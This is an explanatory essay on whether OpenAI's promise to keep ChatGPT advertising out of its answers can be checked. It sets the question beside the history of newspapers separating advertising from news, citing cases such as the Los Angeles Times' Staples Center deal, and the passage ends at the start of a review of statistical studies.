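# Can AI companies' promises to keep advertising out of their answers be verified?

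## What AI companies promise about advertising and answers

Answer independence is the promise that advertising does not change what an AI assistant tells its users. The term comes from OpenAI, which began showing ads to some users of its ChatGPT assistant in February 2026. ChatGPT writes each reply for a single conversation, so a user who asks which mattress to buy or how to pay off a debt would have nothing to compare the reply with if it slightly favoured a company that pays OpenAI. Users therefore have to trust the promise unless someone better placed can check it.

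### The wording of the promise

OpenAI made the promise in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), a post signed by the executive Fidji Simo and dated 16 January, about three weeks before the first ad ran. The post lists five principles. Under "Answer independence", OpenAI writes, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." It also says that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that ads are always separate and clearly labelled. Under "Long-term value", it promises not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and to put user trust and user experience ahead of revenue. The other three principles cover the company's mission, the privacy of conversations and the user's control over ads, including a way to avoid them altogether.

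OpenAI also says on its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" its responses, and that by default ChatGPT cannot see the ads that appear next to its answers.

OpenAI's executives have put it in other ways. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in Complex's *OpenAI Plans ChatGPT Ads, Premium Users Won’t Be Affected*. Asad Awan, who leads the advertising business, told reporters in May that paid placements have no bearing on how the core organic model operates, according to Quartz (2026). ("Organic" is an advertising term. The organic answer is the assistant's own reply, as distinct from the labelled ad below it.)

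These promises exclude different things. Suppose that no advertiser ever pays for a mention, but OpenAI trains its next model partly on which conversations ended in a click on an ad. Altman's statement would still be true, because nobody paid to influence an answer. The statement that advertisers have no ability to alter responses would also be true, because the advertisers did nothing. But it would no longer be true that OpenAI optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, and the answers might well have changed. Users presumably care about commercial influence in general, meaning any difference a commercial interest makes to the answer they would otherwise have got. Only the broadest of OpenAI's statements covers that.

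### How an assistant produces an answer, and how an ad joins it

A rough account of how ChatGPT works helps show where such an influence could enter. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, the model calculates how likely each possible next fragment is. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

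Training sets a model's weights in stages. In the first, the model learns language and a great deal of knowledge by practising predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous general collection. Post-training then teaches it to behave like a helpful assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, and people or other models rate the answers it produces. Often a second model, the reward model, learns from those ratings to score answers automatically, and training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The assistant gradually picks up whatever traits raise the score, including ones nobody meant to encourage.

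A model's weights are normally fixed when a user types a question, and the reply depends on those weights and the text the model receives. That text includes the question, the conversation so far, and usually a system prompt (standing instructions from the company that the user does not normally see). It sometimes also includes notes from earlier chats, and often material the software has retrieved for that question, such as web pages or product listings.

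Revenue could influence a model's answers in several ways. An instruction in the system prompt to favour a sponsor would take effect at once and stop as soon as someone deleted it. A slanted set of retrieved pages would affect only the questions that triggered the search. A training reward that happened to favour profitable answers would change the model's weights, and so affect everyone who uses that model, including subscribers who never see an ad.

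OpenAI says a separate system chooses the ad, based on the context and intent of the current conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and the advertiser's hints and targeting choices. If the user has left personalisation on, past chats and memory can also count. The system ranks eligible ads by factors including relevance and the advertisers' bids, and the winning ad appears below the answer. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets the conversation and runs the auctions. "Separate systems" therefore means that the model that writes the answer is different from the one that runs the ad auctions.

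The separation is also one-way. OpenAI lists the current chat thread, "including personalized model responses", among the signals it uses to personalise ads, so by design the answer affects which ad is shown. OpenAI's promise is that ads do not influence the answer.

OpenAI names one exception. A user can select "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, which passes the ad to the chat model. If the user has allowed ChatGPT to refer to past chats, that exchange can also come up in later chats. OpenAI says advertisers do not influence ChatGPT's answers about the ad. But the advertiser wrote the ad, which is now part of the text the model uses to write its reply. The promise can therefore only mean something weaker here, roughly that the model treats the ad as the subject of discussion and not as a reliable source or an instruction to follow.

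### The commitment in the Model Spec

The advertising principles contain little about training, but OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, goes further. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which OpenAI published on 25 March, describes two relevant commitments. OpenAI says that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Under the heading "No other objectives", it also says it intends to shape answers around what benefits the user, "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site".

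The first commitment covers the system prompt and the second covers training. Like the principle on long-term value, the second extends beyond advertising, because "revenue" includes subscriptions and sales as well as ads. Both are hard to check because they concern what OpenAI intends. A company could fully keep both while its models picked up a commercial slant that nobody had planned. OpenAI is fairly open about this. It says these commitments go beyond directly measurable behaviour, calls the Spec a target and not a claim that its models already comply, and lists ways in which training can teach behaviour that contradicts the document.

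OpenAI has since rewritten the Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the 29 October version, which reorganises the guidance around five values, adds some sections and retires others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. That is some reason to expect that the revenue commitment survived, but a single clause could have changed even if the texts are similar overall. Anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to the commitment should therefore quote the October text, not the March description.

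### ChatGPT ads from February to December 2026

The first ads in ChatGPT appeared in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, an $8-a-month plan. More expensive plans stayed free of ads. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) records the spread to other countries up to August, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* cover the later expansion. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave the latest revenue figures at an industry event in early December, as reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

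| Date (2026) | Countries | Advertisers | Annualised ad revenue | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 February | 1 | | | OpenAI |
| 11 August | 9 | | | OpenAI |
| 31 August | over 40 | tens of thousands | $1 billion | OpenAI |
| 21 October | 89 | over 100,000 | | OpenAI |
| Before the holiday season | | | $2 billion | EconoTimes |
| After Cyber Monday (30 November) | | | $3 billion | EconoTimes |

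Sources disagree on how many countries had ChatGPT ads in October. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83, up from 63 in September. But adding 26 countries to 63 makes 89, so OpenAI's own number is probably right.

An annualised figure, or run rate, projects revenue from a recent period over twelve months. The days around Cyber Monday are about the most flattering period for an advertising business, so the $2 billion run rate from before the holidays is the safer guide. OpenAI's total run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Advertising would then bring in roughly 4 to 6 per cent of the total. Such a small share might suggest that OpenAI has little reason to risk its users'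 trust for ads. However, the company's total is about 20 per cent below its internal expectations, according to the same reporting, while the advertising run rate has at least doubled since August. Advertising may therefore gain influence inside OpenAI, as growing business lines tend to do when the rest of a company stalls.

OpenAI has also changed what it sells to advertisers. At first it charged them by the thousand views. On 5 May, in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), it announced a self-service Ads Manager and cost-per-click bidding, under which an advertiser pays only when someone clicks. It had also recently launched tools that record what people do after clicking, such as buying something or signing up. By 18 August, when it announced its move into 31 European markets in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), advertisers could optimise campaigns for those later actions and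 target particular places or custom audiences. By the end of that month, advertisers were bidding for clicks or outcomes in most campaigns.

OpenAI has changed how it ranks ads. At launch, it said that when several advertisers were eligible, it would show the one most relevant to the chat first. Its help page now lists both relevance and bids as ranking factors. Neither document gives the date of the change.

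ChatGPT's ads have also expanded to more users, formats and types of advertiser. Advertisers in the United States could reach logged-out users by May, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. OpenAI has tested multi-image ads that appear while ChatGPT generates a picture. At the end of October, it introduced a wider standard ad and opened multi-image ads to all advertisers, according to Schwartz (2026), *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More*. Some health and financial companies may now advertise if they meet strict criteria, but political advertising is still barred.

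OpenAI has changed the wording of its rule about where ads may appear. In January, it ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The help page now rules them out near sensitive topics, including "personal health", but omits "or regulated". The change may be loose drafting, but it may also allow an ad beside a general question about vitamins or mortgages.

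### Which of these changes touch the promise

Most of these changes do not give ads a new way to influence answers. With more countries, more advertisers and a wider box under the answer, a breach of the promise would reach more people and earn more money, but the ads would have no new route into the answer. The same is true of admitting health and financial advertisers, although a slanted answer about a loan could do more harm than one about hot sauce.

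Ranking ads by bids does not breach the promise either. A high bid can move an ad from second place to first, but it does not change the answer above the ad. Users should read the ad differently, though, because it is no longer simply the most relevant one available.

Payment by click or by sale matters more because it changes OpenAI's incentives. When advertisers pay per view, OpenAI earns the same from an ad whatever the answer above it contains. It does have a reason to keep people chatting so that they see more ads, which is why the promise not to optimise for time spent is useful. When advertisers pay per click or per sale, revenue depends on what users do after reading the answer, and the answer can influence that. An answer explaining that the cheap version is good enough, or that the user already owns something suitable, costs OpenAI money. Nothing obliges the company to act on this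 incentive, but it has built tools to measure which ads lead to purchases, and it says better measurement can improve how it matches ads to conversations. The promise to keep advertising out of answers depends on those measurements staying on the advertising side and never becoming part of the score used in post-training.

New formats could also make it harder to keep the promise that ads will be separate and clearly labelled. In January OpenAI wrote that users might soon be able to question an ad directly before buying, and in August it said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. In advertising, "native" usually means that the ad takes the form of the material around it. A clearly labelled ad that holds a conversation could still be much harder to tell apart from the assistant than a box with a picture of a hot-sauce bottle.

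### Revenue without advertising

A company that sells no ads can truthfully say that ads do not influence its assistant's answers, but it may still have many reasons to prefer some answers to others. If it sells subscriptions, it gains when the assistant flatters people into staying or steers them towards a more expensive plan. If it charges by usage, it gains from longer answers and extra steps. If it takes a commission on purchases, it gains when the assistant recommends buying, especially from the shops that pay the most. Nearly every AI company also has its own products, which its assistant could recommend over a rival's.

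OpenAI has several of these incentives at once. It calls advertising one pillar of a business that also includes consumer subscriptions, enterprise contracts and usage-based charges to developers. On 13 November it introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets ChatGPT's agent pay for a sweater or a hotel room once the user has approved the merchant, the items, the total and the card (OpenAI, *Mga note ng pag-release*, 2026). If OpenAI took a fee on such purchases, it would have a financial interest in the recommendations that led to them. A promise confined to ads would not cover that interest, but the Spec's commitment on revenue, as OpenAI described it in March, would.

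An auditor who tested only for advertisers' influence could therefore pass an assistant that consistently favoured its maker's own shop.

### Promise, disclosure and verification

Everything OpenAI has published on the subject is either a promise or a disclosure. A promise is a commitment about conduct, such as that ads will not influence answers. A disclosure is information a company chooses to release about what it does, such as which factors rank its ads or that ChatGPT cannot see them by default. Disclosures are useful because they are specific enough to be proved false. If someone found an ad's text in the chat model's input when the user had not shared it, the help page's statement that ChatGPT cannot see ads by default would be false, regardless of anyone's intent. But the company still decides what to disclose, and readers still have to trust that the information is accurate.

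Verification requires someone outside the commercial team to run a check that the company could fail, using evidence that the team does not control. Some of OpenAI's disclosures do not meet this standard. In March it reported that the early results of its pilot showed "no impact on consumer trust metrics". Those metrics measure how users feel and have almost no bearing on whether ads influence answers, because users who cannot detect a slanted answer will go on trusting it.

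The Model Spec Evals, which OpenAI released in March, come closer. They are test scenarios that measure how well its models' behavior follows the Spec, and a model can fail them. But OpenAI wrote the scenarios, and it aimed to cover as much of the Spec as possible with a small number of examples. A handful of prompts might catch an assistant that openly pushes a sponsor's product, but would be very unlikely to catch one that recommends advertisers slightly more often than it otherwise would. Scenarios of this kind also can't show what OpenAI rewarded during training.

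## How newspapers separated advertising from news, and how the separation weakened

For most of the twentieth century, American newspapers made their readers much the same promise that OpenAI now makes to its users. Advertisers paid most of the bills, editors said, but had no say in the news. Papers tried to keep the promise through the way they organised themselves. The people who sold advertising and the people who wrote the news worked in separate departments, under separate bosses, and had as little to do with each other as possible. Journalists called this "the wall", or the separation of church and state. (They thought of themselves as the church.)

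### Building the wall

Most early American newspapers promoted their owners' politics. *An Uneasy Alliance of News and Ads*, by the Los Angeles Times media critic David Shaw, traces how this changed. Around the turn of the twentieth century, publishers sought more readers and dropped the open partisanship that would have put off half of them. Daily circulation rose tenfold between 1880 and 1920. The papers also came to depend on advertising, which by the 1990s supplied about 80 per cent of a typical paper's revenue. This gave readers a new reason for distrust, and the industry responded by putting a wall between news and advertising.

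At the big papers the separation could be nearly total. Bill Kovach, an editor at the New York Times in the 1970s and 1980s, told Shaw that the idea of discussing advertising, circulation or even the newsroom's own budget with anyone was "nonexistent". Some accommodations were normal. Airlines had their scheduled ads taken out on days when the paper was covering a plane crash, and nobody minded. But a reputable paper would have refused an advertising executive who asked for a milder crash story. The news could affect which ads ran, but not the reverse, and OpenAI describes the same one-way rule for ChatGPT.

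According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chicago Tribune for a long time programmed the elevators that served its business departments to skip the fourth floor, where the news staff worked. After a remodelling the elevators stopped at every floor, and the editor, Howard Tyner, joked that advertising people could now visit without getting "bitten or shot". The best-known story about the wall between news and advertising seems to exaggerate this arrangement. It says the Tribune had separate elevators for journalists and business staff so that the two never met. That version may come from Tribune Tower's two sets of elevators, which were the local and express services of an ordinary skyscraper.

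Henry Luce built the most formal version of this separation at Time Inc., the magazine company he co-founded. For the first 15 years, according to Time's *He Ran the Course*, Luce was both editor and publisher, and helped plan advertising promotion as well as the journalism. Then, while Life magazine was getting established, he gave every magazine its own publisher as well as an editor. Andrew Heiskell, later the company's chairman, thought Luce wanted a structure that would still be balanced when Luce no longer owned the company, according to Columbia University Libraries' oral history *Andrew Heiskell* (2006).

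In Sports Illustrated's *A Letter from the Chairman of the Board* (1979), Heiskell told readers that Time Inc.'s editor-in-chief reported to the board of directors, not to the chairman or the president. An executive who lost an advertising account because of a story therefore had no authority over the editor who ran it. Heiskell was more modest about the arrangement in another part of the interviews held by Columbia University, where he called the reporting line "as important symbolically as it was anything else".

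### The law and the codes

In 1912 Congress passed the Newspaper Publicity Act, which required publications that used the cheap second-class postal rate to mark any article they were paid to print as an "advertisement" or face a fine of $50 to $500. The Supreme Court upheld the act the following year. The law covered only what a paper was paid to print. It did not apply when an editor softened a story to please an advertiser, or dropped it and left nothing to label.

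The profession tried to cover the rest with codes. In 1923 the American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted its Canons of Journalism, which required newspapers to be loyal only to the public interest. The society soon had to decide whether to enforce the canons against Frederick Bonfils, co-owner of the Denver Post, who had taken money in connection with the Teapot Dome oil scandal. After years of argument, it left compliance voluntary. The Society of Professional Journalists later told its members to refuse advertisers favoured treatment, but it also had no way to enforce this. The American Society of Magazine Editors could impose a small penalty by barring offenders from the National Magazine Awards, which it ran. Individual papers also wrote their own rules. The New York Times' handbook for its news staff, *Ethical Journalism* (2004), opens with a 1998 joint declaration by the paper's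 news, editorial and business leaders that the paper's greatest strength was its "authority and reputation".

Codes at least affected what people would admit to. The trade magazine Editor & Publisher surveyed 105 editors and 60 publishers in 1999, and more than 80 per cent said a paper should never kill, delay or alter a story because it might make an advertiser look bad. About 9 per cent said they had already killed or altered one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Journalism Is a Very Different Business*.

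### Who watched

Nobody had the job of checking whether papers followed these rules. Reporters and their unions, rival papers, and press critics such as George Seldes and A. J. Liebling kept watch instead. Some papers also employed an ombudsman, a journalist who investigated readers' complaints and published the findings. The Louisville Courier-Journal appointed the first in the United States in 1967. An ombudsman could be effective once a problem had become public. In July 2009, Politico revealed that the Washington Post was offering lobbyists paid access to its journalists at dinners in the publisher's home. Within two weeks, the Post's ombudsman, Andrew Alexander, published a critical account of how it had happened. But each paper paid its own ombudsman and decided whether to have one.

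Two Chicago cases from the late 1990s, both reported in the Los Angeles Times, illustrate what such watchers could and couldn't establish. In the first, the Tribune made a marketing deal with Starbucks for 90 of its coffee shops to stock the paper. A day after the Tribune's staff publication celebrated the deal, the paper ran a flattering article about Starbucks' chief executive at the top of a feature section. Tribune editors called this a coincidence, and the reporter said he had thought of the article himself without knowing about the deal. That may well be true, but an outsider couldn't tell, because the article would have looked the same either way.

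At the rival Sun-Times, the executive editor, Larry Green, openly favoured advertisers in what he called "discretionary" stories, such as when choosing which department store's Santa to photograph. The policy was not supposed to affect real news. After Versace's murder in 1997, a reporter wrote about local sales of the designer's clothing, and the printed article left out Neiman Marcus, which was the city's largest seller of Versace but did not advertise in the Sun-Times. Colleagues said that she had included the store and had complained about the cut. The paper's editor said that any cut came from normal editing. Green had heard nothing about it until the Los Angeles Times called, but conceded that lower-level editors might have applied his policy too widely. If so, they cut the store without being ordered to, because they had learned what their boss liked, and only people who knew the original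 draft could tell.

### Circulation had auditors

Newspapers did let outsiders check another claim, the number of copies they sold. Advertisers paid according to that number, and in the early twentieth century publishers routinely exaggerated it. In 1914 advertisers, advertising agencies and publishers set up the Audit Bureau of Circulations, whose auditors visited newspaper offices and compared claimed sales with records of press runs, returned copies and subscribers' payments. A publisher could refuse an audit, but would then have trouble selling national advertising.

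These audits sometimes failed. In 2004 Newsday, on Long Island, and its Spanish-language sister paper Hoy admitted inflating their circulation. The Chicago Sun-Times also admitted inflating its circulation that year, by up to about 50,000 copies a day. Staff had falsified the records the auditors relied on. Newsday had to confront the problem because advertisers sued. The advertisers were losing money and had a specific published number to contest.

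Editorial independence never had an equivalent outside check. The closest early attempt in the United States was the National News Council, which heard complaints about accuracy and fairness from 1973 until it closed in 1984. It relied on publishers' goodwill, and the New York Times refused to cooperate. The Journalism Trust Initiative, started by Reporters Without Borders, published a standard in 2019 that outside auditors can use to certify news organisations. The standard covers matters such as whether an organisation discloses its owners and sources of revenue and has rules to protect its editors. Because the audit covers structure and disclosure, an auditor can confirm that a rule exists without knowing whether a particular story was cut to please an advertiser.

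There are fairly ordinary reasons why circulation was audited and independence was not. An auditor can count copies, but checking independence means knowing what a paper would have printed if the advertiser had not been a customer. The advertisers who demanded the circulation audit were few and rich, and they lost money directly when circulation was overstated. Readers were numerous, and each lost very little when a paper favored its advertisers. Advertisers had the power to insist on an audit of independence, but they benefited from that favoritism.

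### The Staples Center deal

The best-documented breach happened at the Los Angeles Times in 1999. Mark Willes, a cereal company executive for 15 years, took over its parent company, Times Mirror, in 1995 and promised to "use a bazooka, if necessary" on the wall between news and advertising. In September 1997 he also made himself publisher of the paper. *Down and Out in L.A.* (Prochnau, 2000) recounts that on 9 October the company announced that "general managers" from the business side would work alongside the editors of each section. The same day, some directors objected to Willes being his own boss. One of them, Michael Armstrong, later said that a chief executive's job is to keep an eye on the publisher. Michael Parks, the new editor, assured people that journalists of integrity could discuss plans with the business side without compromising their judgment. The following spring he still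 maintained that there was nothing to worry about, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cooperation Within Times Viewed With Trepidation*.

Most of what is known about the deal comes from Shaw's long investigation, the Los Angeles Times' *Crossing the Line* (1999). A new sports arena, Staples Center, was signing up "founding partners", most of which paid $2 million to $3 million a year for exclusive rights. The paper would not spend that much. Its contract, signed on 17 December 1998, came to about $1.6 million a year for five years: $800,000 in cash, $500,000 in free advertising and an estimated $300,000 from "joint revenue opportunities". Clause 5d listed a special section of the paper as one such opportunity and set a goal of about $300,000 in annual profit for each side.

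Business executives and two managing editors, John Lindsay and John Arthur, met on 4 March 1999 to discuss how to cover the arena's opening. One executive remembered someone mentioning the profit-sharing "very clearly and openly". The editors insisted that nobody had linked it to anything they would publish. Most participants agreed that copies of the contract were in the room, and Lindsay remembered getting one and not reading it. The meeting had no printed agenda and nobody took minutes, so Shaw could not settle who was right.

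Lindsay did not want the paper to produce an editorial section about a business partner. Later that month Parks overruled Lindsay and gave the arena an entire issue of the Sunday magazine. Parks knew about the partnership but said he had taken it for an ordinary promotional arrangement. He still had not read the contract when Shaw interviewed him. "They don't read our stories. I don't read their contracts," he said. On 30 March the business side met to plan the issue, this time with an agenda. Its first item was "content ideas and recommendations." It also listed the revenue share owed to Staples Center and required seven people to attend, all from the business side.

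The magazine came out on 10 October with 168 pages. Kathryn Downing, who had succeeded Willes as publisher that summer, said she had deliberately kept the profit-sharing from Parks. She reasoned, mistakenly, that nobody could doubt the newsroom's independence if nobody in it knew about the deal. Ignorance might well protect a writer from temptation, but the business side had still needed a publication whose profits it could share, and the paper had still gone into partnership with the subject of its coverage. OpenAI says its chat model cannot see ads by default. This protection is similar, and similarly incomplete, because advertising could still influence the people who decide what the model should do.

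The secret was badly kept, and the business staff discussed the arrangement openly for most of 1999. John McKeon, the senior vice president for advertising, had worked in newspapers for more than 20 years. He knew about the arrangement by March, and his only objection was that it might not make enough money. Several editors and some reporters learned of it before publication, some more than three weeks before, but none of them suggested to Parks that the paper should destroy the magazines or tell its readers.

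Parks first told staff that he had found out after printing, but later thought it might have been at a meeting around 14 September. Shaw checked with the printing company, whose representative said that most of the magazine went to press between 21 and 26 September. If Parks's later recollection is right, he and Downing had about a week to stop it. Shaw's check is a small example of proper verification because the printer's dates did not depend on the memory of anyone under investigation.

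### How the deal came out, and the paper's inquiry

Rival publications broke the story, according to Salon's *Who really broke the L.A. Times-Staples Center story?* (1999). The Los Angeles Business Journal was first, reporting a day after publication that the arena's president had described the magazine as a joint venture. The L.A. Times's spokesman disliked the phrase and said that Staples had no editorial involvement. The weekly New Times reported the profit split on 21 October, and the New York Times covered the story on 26 October.

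Most of the newsroom learned of it that morning. A petition went round on the 27th, and more than 300 journalists eventually signed it. Henry Weinstein, a legal affairs reporter who helped organise the protest, said in Democracy Now!'s *L.A. Times Secret Financial Deal Rocks Its Newsroom* (1999) that he had never seen colleagues sign a petition so fast. On the 28th staff confronted Downing in the cafeteria. Otis Chandler, a revered former publisher, blamed the breakdown of the wall, among other things, in a statement reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Otis Chandler Assails Times' Top Executives Amid Controversy*.

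The paper then gave Shaw six weeks to investigate it, and he interviewed more than 125 people. The Los Angeles Times' *A Business Deal Done* describes the precautions. George Cotliar, a former managing editor who had retired two years earlier, edited the report. He and Shaw chose three production editors, the only other people to see the text before publication. The paper's editor, the publisher and the chief executive had no say in it. The 14-page report ran on 20 December and sharply criticized all three.

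The alternative paper OC Weekly was unimpressed. The paper could have hired an outside reporter, it argued, and had chosen an employee of 25 years' standing who was sometimes sympathetic to his bosses and dismissive of the small papers that had beaten his own to the story. It also complained that Shaw had accepted management's refusal to release the exact terms of the deal. That last complaint is a bit unfair, since he pieced together the approximate terms from other sources. (They corrected a widespread error. Several papers had reported that the Times was splitting $2 million with the arena, when it owed about $300,000.)

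OC Weekly's stronger point was about a front-page letter that Downing and Parks published the day before Shaw's report. They wrote that a review had found "a handful of situations" inconsistent with journalistic independence, which they were correcting, but they named none of them. Readers therefore learned a great deal about one breach that other papers had already exposed, and nothing about the ones that only the company knew of.

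The paper reformed by adopting guidelines that barred dealings with advertisers in which coverage was required, implied or restricted, and by adding an assistant to the editor to oversee them. The overseer therefore worked inside the paper, under the editor. In March 2000 the Tribune Company agreed to buy Times Mirror, and Willes, Downing and Parks all left in the changeover.

People in the industry drew opposite lessons. Willes thought the deal had happened because the two sides talked too little, and some executives quoted in *After the Wall* (Campbell, 2000) agreed that the real trouble was how much of the wall between news and advertising remained. They had a point, since an editor who had read the contract would probably have objected. But McKeon and the editors who found out in September already had enough information. They needed a reason to speak up and someone with the power to stop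 the presses who would listen. Former executives told Shaw that Willes and Downing did not take cautionary advice well, and many experienced managers had already left.

### Time Inc. changes its reporting lines

Los Angeles Times executives breached a separation that was still official policy, whereas Time Inc. formally removed part of its own. On 31 October 2013, as it prepared to separate from Time Warner, Time Inc. (2013) announced that its editors would report to the business executives who ran their divisions, and abolished the post of editor-in-chief. A new chief content officer would oversee editorial policy but have only "dotted-line" responsibility for editors, meaning that they would report to that officer secondarily. Joe Ripp, the chief executive, saw no loss in this. When told that church and state meant editors could not talk to advertisers, he answered "Why?", according to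 a Wall Street Journal interview excerpted by Nieman Lab (2015).

In August 2014, the website Gawker published an internal spreadsheet from Time Inc., the publisher of Sports Illustrated, that scored writers and editors at the magazine's website from one to ten. The criteria included quality of writing, productivity and whether a person's work was "beneficial to advertiser relationship", according to CNNMoney's *One way Time Inc. judges writers* (2014). One writer scored ten on the advertiser criterion and another scored two. Gawker got the spreadsheet from the Newspaper Guild, a union that was negotiating a contract with Time Inc. The union said that the company had used the scores to choose whom to lay off, and had dismissed people it rated highly as writers. The magazine called that interpretation misleading, according to PBS's *Time Inc. rated writers on ad value, leaked spreadsheet shows*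 (2014).

Nothing in the leak ties the scores to the new reporting lines, and the union had a bargaining reason to publicise the scores. But the category itself is hard to explain away. A writer whose job may depend on such a score doesn't have to be ordered to write a favourable story. Anyone looking for this pressure would have learned far more from the appraisal form than from the published organisation chart.

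Advertising also moved closer to the journalism on the page. Under Ripp, Time put ads on its covers and the company opened a studio where staff made editorial and sponsored material under one roof, according to Digiday's *From native ads to niche sites*. In July 2016 the company partly reversed its reorganisation, and all its American editors again reported to a chief content officer, Alan Murray. The announcement of this change, carried by Fortune (2016), also described branded content as a large opportunity.

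### Sponsored articles, missing stories and deleted posts

Other publishers were making similar moves, because online advertising paid badly and articles written for sponsors paid better. Readers might mistake these articles for journalism. In January 2013 The Atlantic published a glowing article about the Church of Scientology, labelled as sponsored, and withdrew it within a day after readers mocked it. The breach was easy to catch because everyone could see the article.

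It is harder to detect when advertising keeps a story out of a newspaper. In February 2015 Peter Oborne, the chief political commentator of Britain's Daily Telegraph, explained on the website openDemocracy why he had resigned. He wrote that HSBC, a large advertiser, had suspended its advertising after the paper investigated accounts at the bank's Jersey branch, and that from early 2013 the paper's executives had discouraged critical stories about the bank. Days before he went public, other news organisations had published leaked files on how HSBC's Swiss bank helped clients avoid tax, and the Telegraph had barely covered them. The Telegraph denied that advertising had affected its journalism. Anyone who compared newspapers could see that the coverage was suspiciously thin, but editors do differ about what is news, and it took an insider to offer an explanation.

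BuzzFeed's case that April left better evidence. The site deleted a staff writer's post criticising an advertising campaign by Dove, whose parent company advertised with BuzzFeed, and Gawker noticed within about a day. Ben Smith, BuzzFeed's editor-in-chief, restored the post and apologised, but denied that advertisers had prompted the deletion. BuzzFeed then reviewed more than 1,000 posts that it had deleted over the years. It found that editors had removed three of them, which criticised Axe, Pepsi and Microsoft's Internet Explorer, after complaints from the business side. This was about as close as any of these publishers came to an audit. The review started from a complete list of deleted posts rather than from a complaint, and it found cases that the company had not acknowledged. But BuzzFeed's own staff carried it out, and it could not include posts that writers never wrote because they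 knew editors would delete them.

Newspapers were meanwhile giving up some of their own monitors. The Washington Post eliminated its ombudsman in 2013 after 43 years. The New York Times, which had created a public editor in 2003 after its reporter Jayson Blair fabricated stories, abolished the job in 2017. Its publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., argued that readers on social media now served as a collective watchdog. Readers are good at catching visible problems, such as the Scientology article, but they can't interview the advertising department.

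### The case against strict separation

Many newspaper people thought the wall was a luxury of the years when papers were local monopolies. Larry Green of the Sun-Times pointed out that his paper was the second in its city, and that several other second papers had already failed. Campbell found journalists in Columbus, Georgia, who liked knowing about their paper's finances, and editors elsewhere who insisted on being "at the table" so they could stop bad ideas early.

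The New York Times made the most influential version of the argument in its internal innovation report, which leaked in May 2014. The newsroom team that wrote it found that talk of "church and state" had kept journalists away from the colleagues who built the paper's website, studied its readers and developed new products. Digital competitors did not keep these groups apart and were better at getting their journalism read. The team wanted the paper to drop the metaphor and have the newsroom work closely with those colleagues.

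The report did not recommend making the newsroom work for the people who sold advertising. A rule that keeps editors from talking to software engineers probably did hurt the paper and did little for its independence, but that doesn't show the paper would have gained from letting advertisers closer to the news. There was some evidence that editorial independence increased advertising revenue. In one year, according to Campbell, the St. Petersburg Times in Florida published 36 special sections produced by its advertising and marketing staff, which brought in an average of $22,000 each, and 44 produced by its journalists, which brought in an average of $50,000. Different subjects may account for part of the gap, but the publisher thought advertisers were paying for credibility.

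### What exposed each breach

The time it took for these cases to come out varied from a day to about two years.

| Breach, or alleged breach | Began | Became public | Through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun-Times cuts a non-advertiser from a story | Summer 1997 | Early 1998 | Colleagues, talking to another paper |
| Los Angeles Times shares profits with Staples Center | December 1998 | October 1999 | Two local rivals |
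| Sports Illustrated scores writers on advertiser relationships | Unknown | August 2014 | A union, by way of Gawker |
| Telegraph discourages stories about HSBC | Early 2013 | February 2015 | A columnist who resigned |
| BuzzFeed removes posts after business-side complaints | By 2013 | April 2015 | An internal review, after press reports |
| BuzzFeed deletes its Dove post | April 2015 | About a day later | Gawker |

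No code, ombudsman or auditor brought any of these cases to light. The one discovered most quickly involved a page that the public had already seen. In the slower ones, somebody had to know what the paper would otherwise have printed, or what was in a contract or spreadsheet, and be angry enough, or have enough to gain, to tell an outsider. When a newspaper cuts a paragraph, at least one employee knows what it said because they wrote it, but a slanted answer from an AI assistant usually has no earlier draft and no author who might object to the change.

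The dates also come only from breaches that somebody discovered, so they probably make detection look faster and more likely than it was. A reporter who quietly stops proposing stories about a big advertiser leaves no deleted post or contract as evidence. If that happened often, only a comparison of many stories would reveal it.

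## What statistical studies found about advertisers' influence on news

Since the early 2000s, economists have tested whether advertisers get better news coverage than they otherwise would have. They collect a large number of published articles and compare them with records of who advertised where, so they don't have to rely on leaked contracts or reporters' complaints. Several of these studies found signs of favouritism, usually modest ones. But Zepke and Pollach call the evidence ambiguous in *Advertiser bias in business news*, a study of British coverage published in June 2026.

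### Why advertisers are hard to compare with other companies

From 1998 to 2002, Money magazine published an annual list of 100 recommended mutual funds. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, compared the list with fund companies' advertising. In an average year, 84 per cent of the companies that had spent more than $1 million on ads in Money over the previous 12 months had at least one fund on the list. Only 7 per cent of companies that had not advertised there had a fund on the list.

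Much of that gap exists because heavy advertisers run more funds. An individual fund from a heavy advertiser had a 3.0 per cent chance of making the list, against 1.3 per cent for a fund from a non-advertiser. Even this remaining gap might not be due to advertisers' influence, because companies with good funds have more reason to advertise them, and an honest editor would choose good funds.

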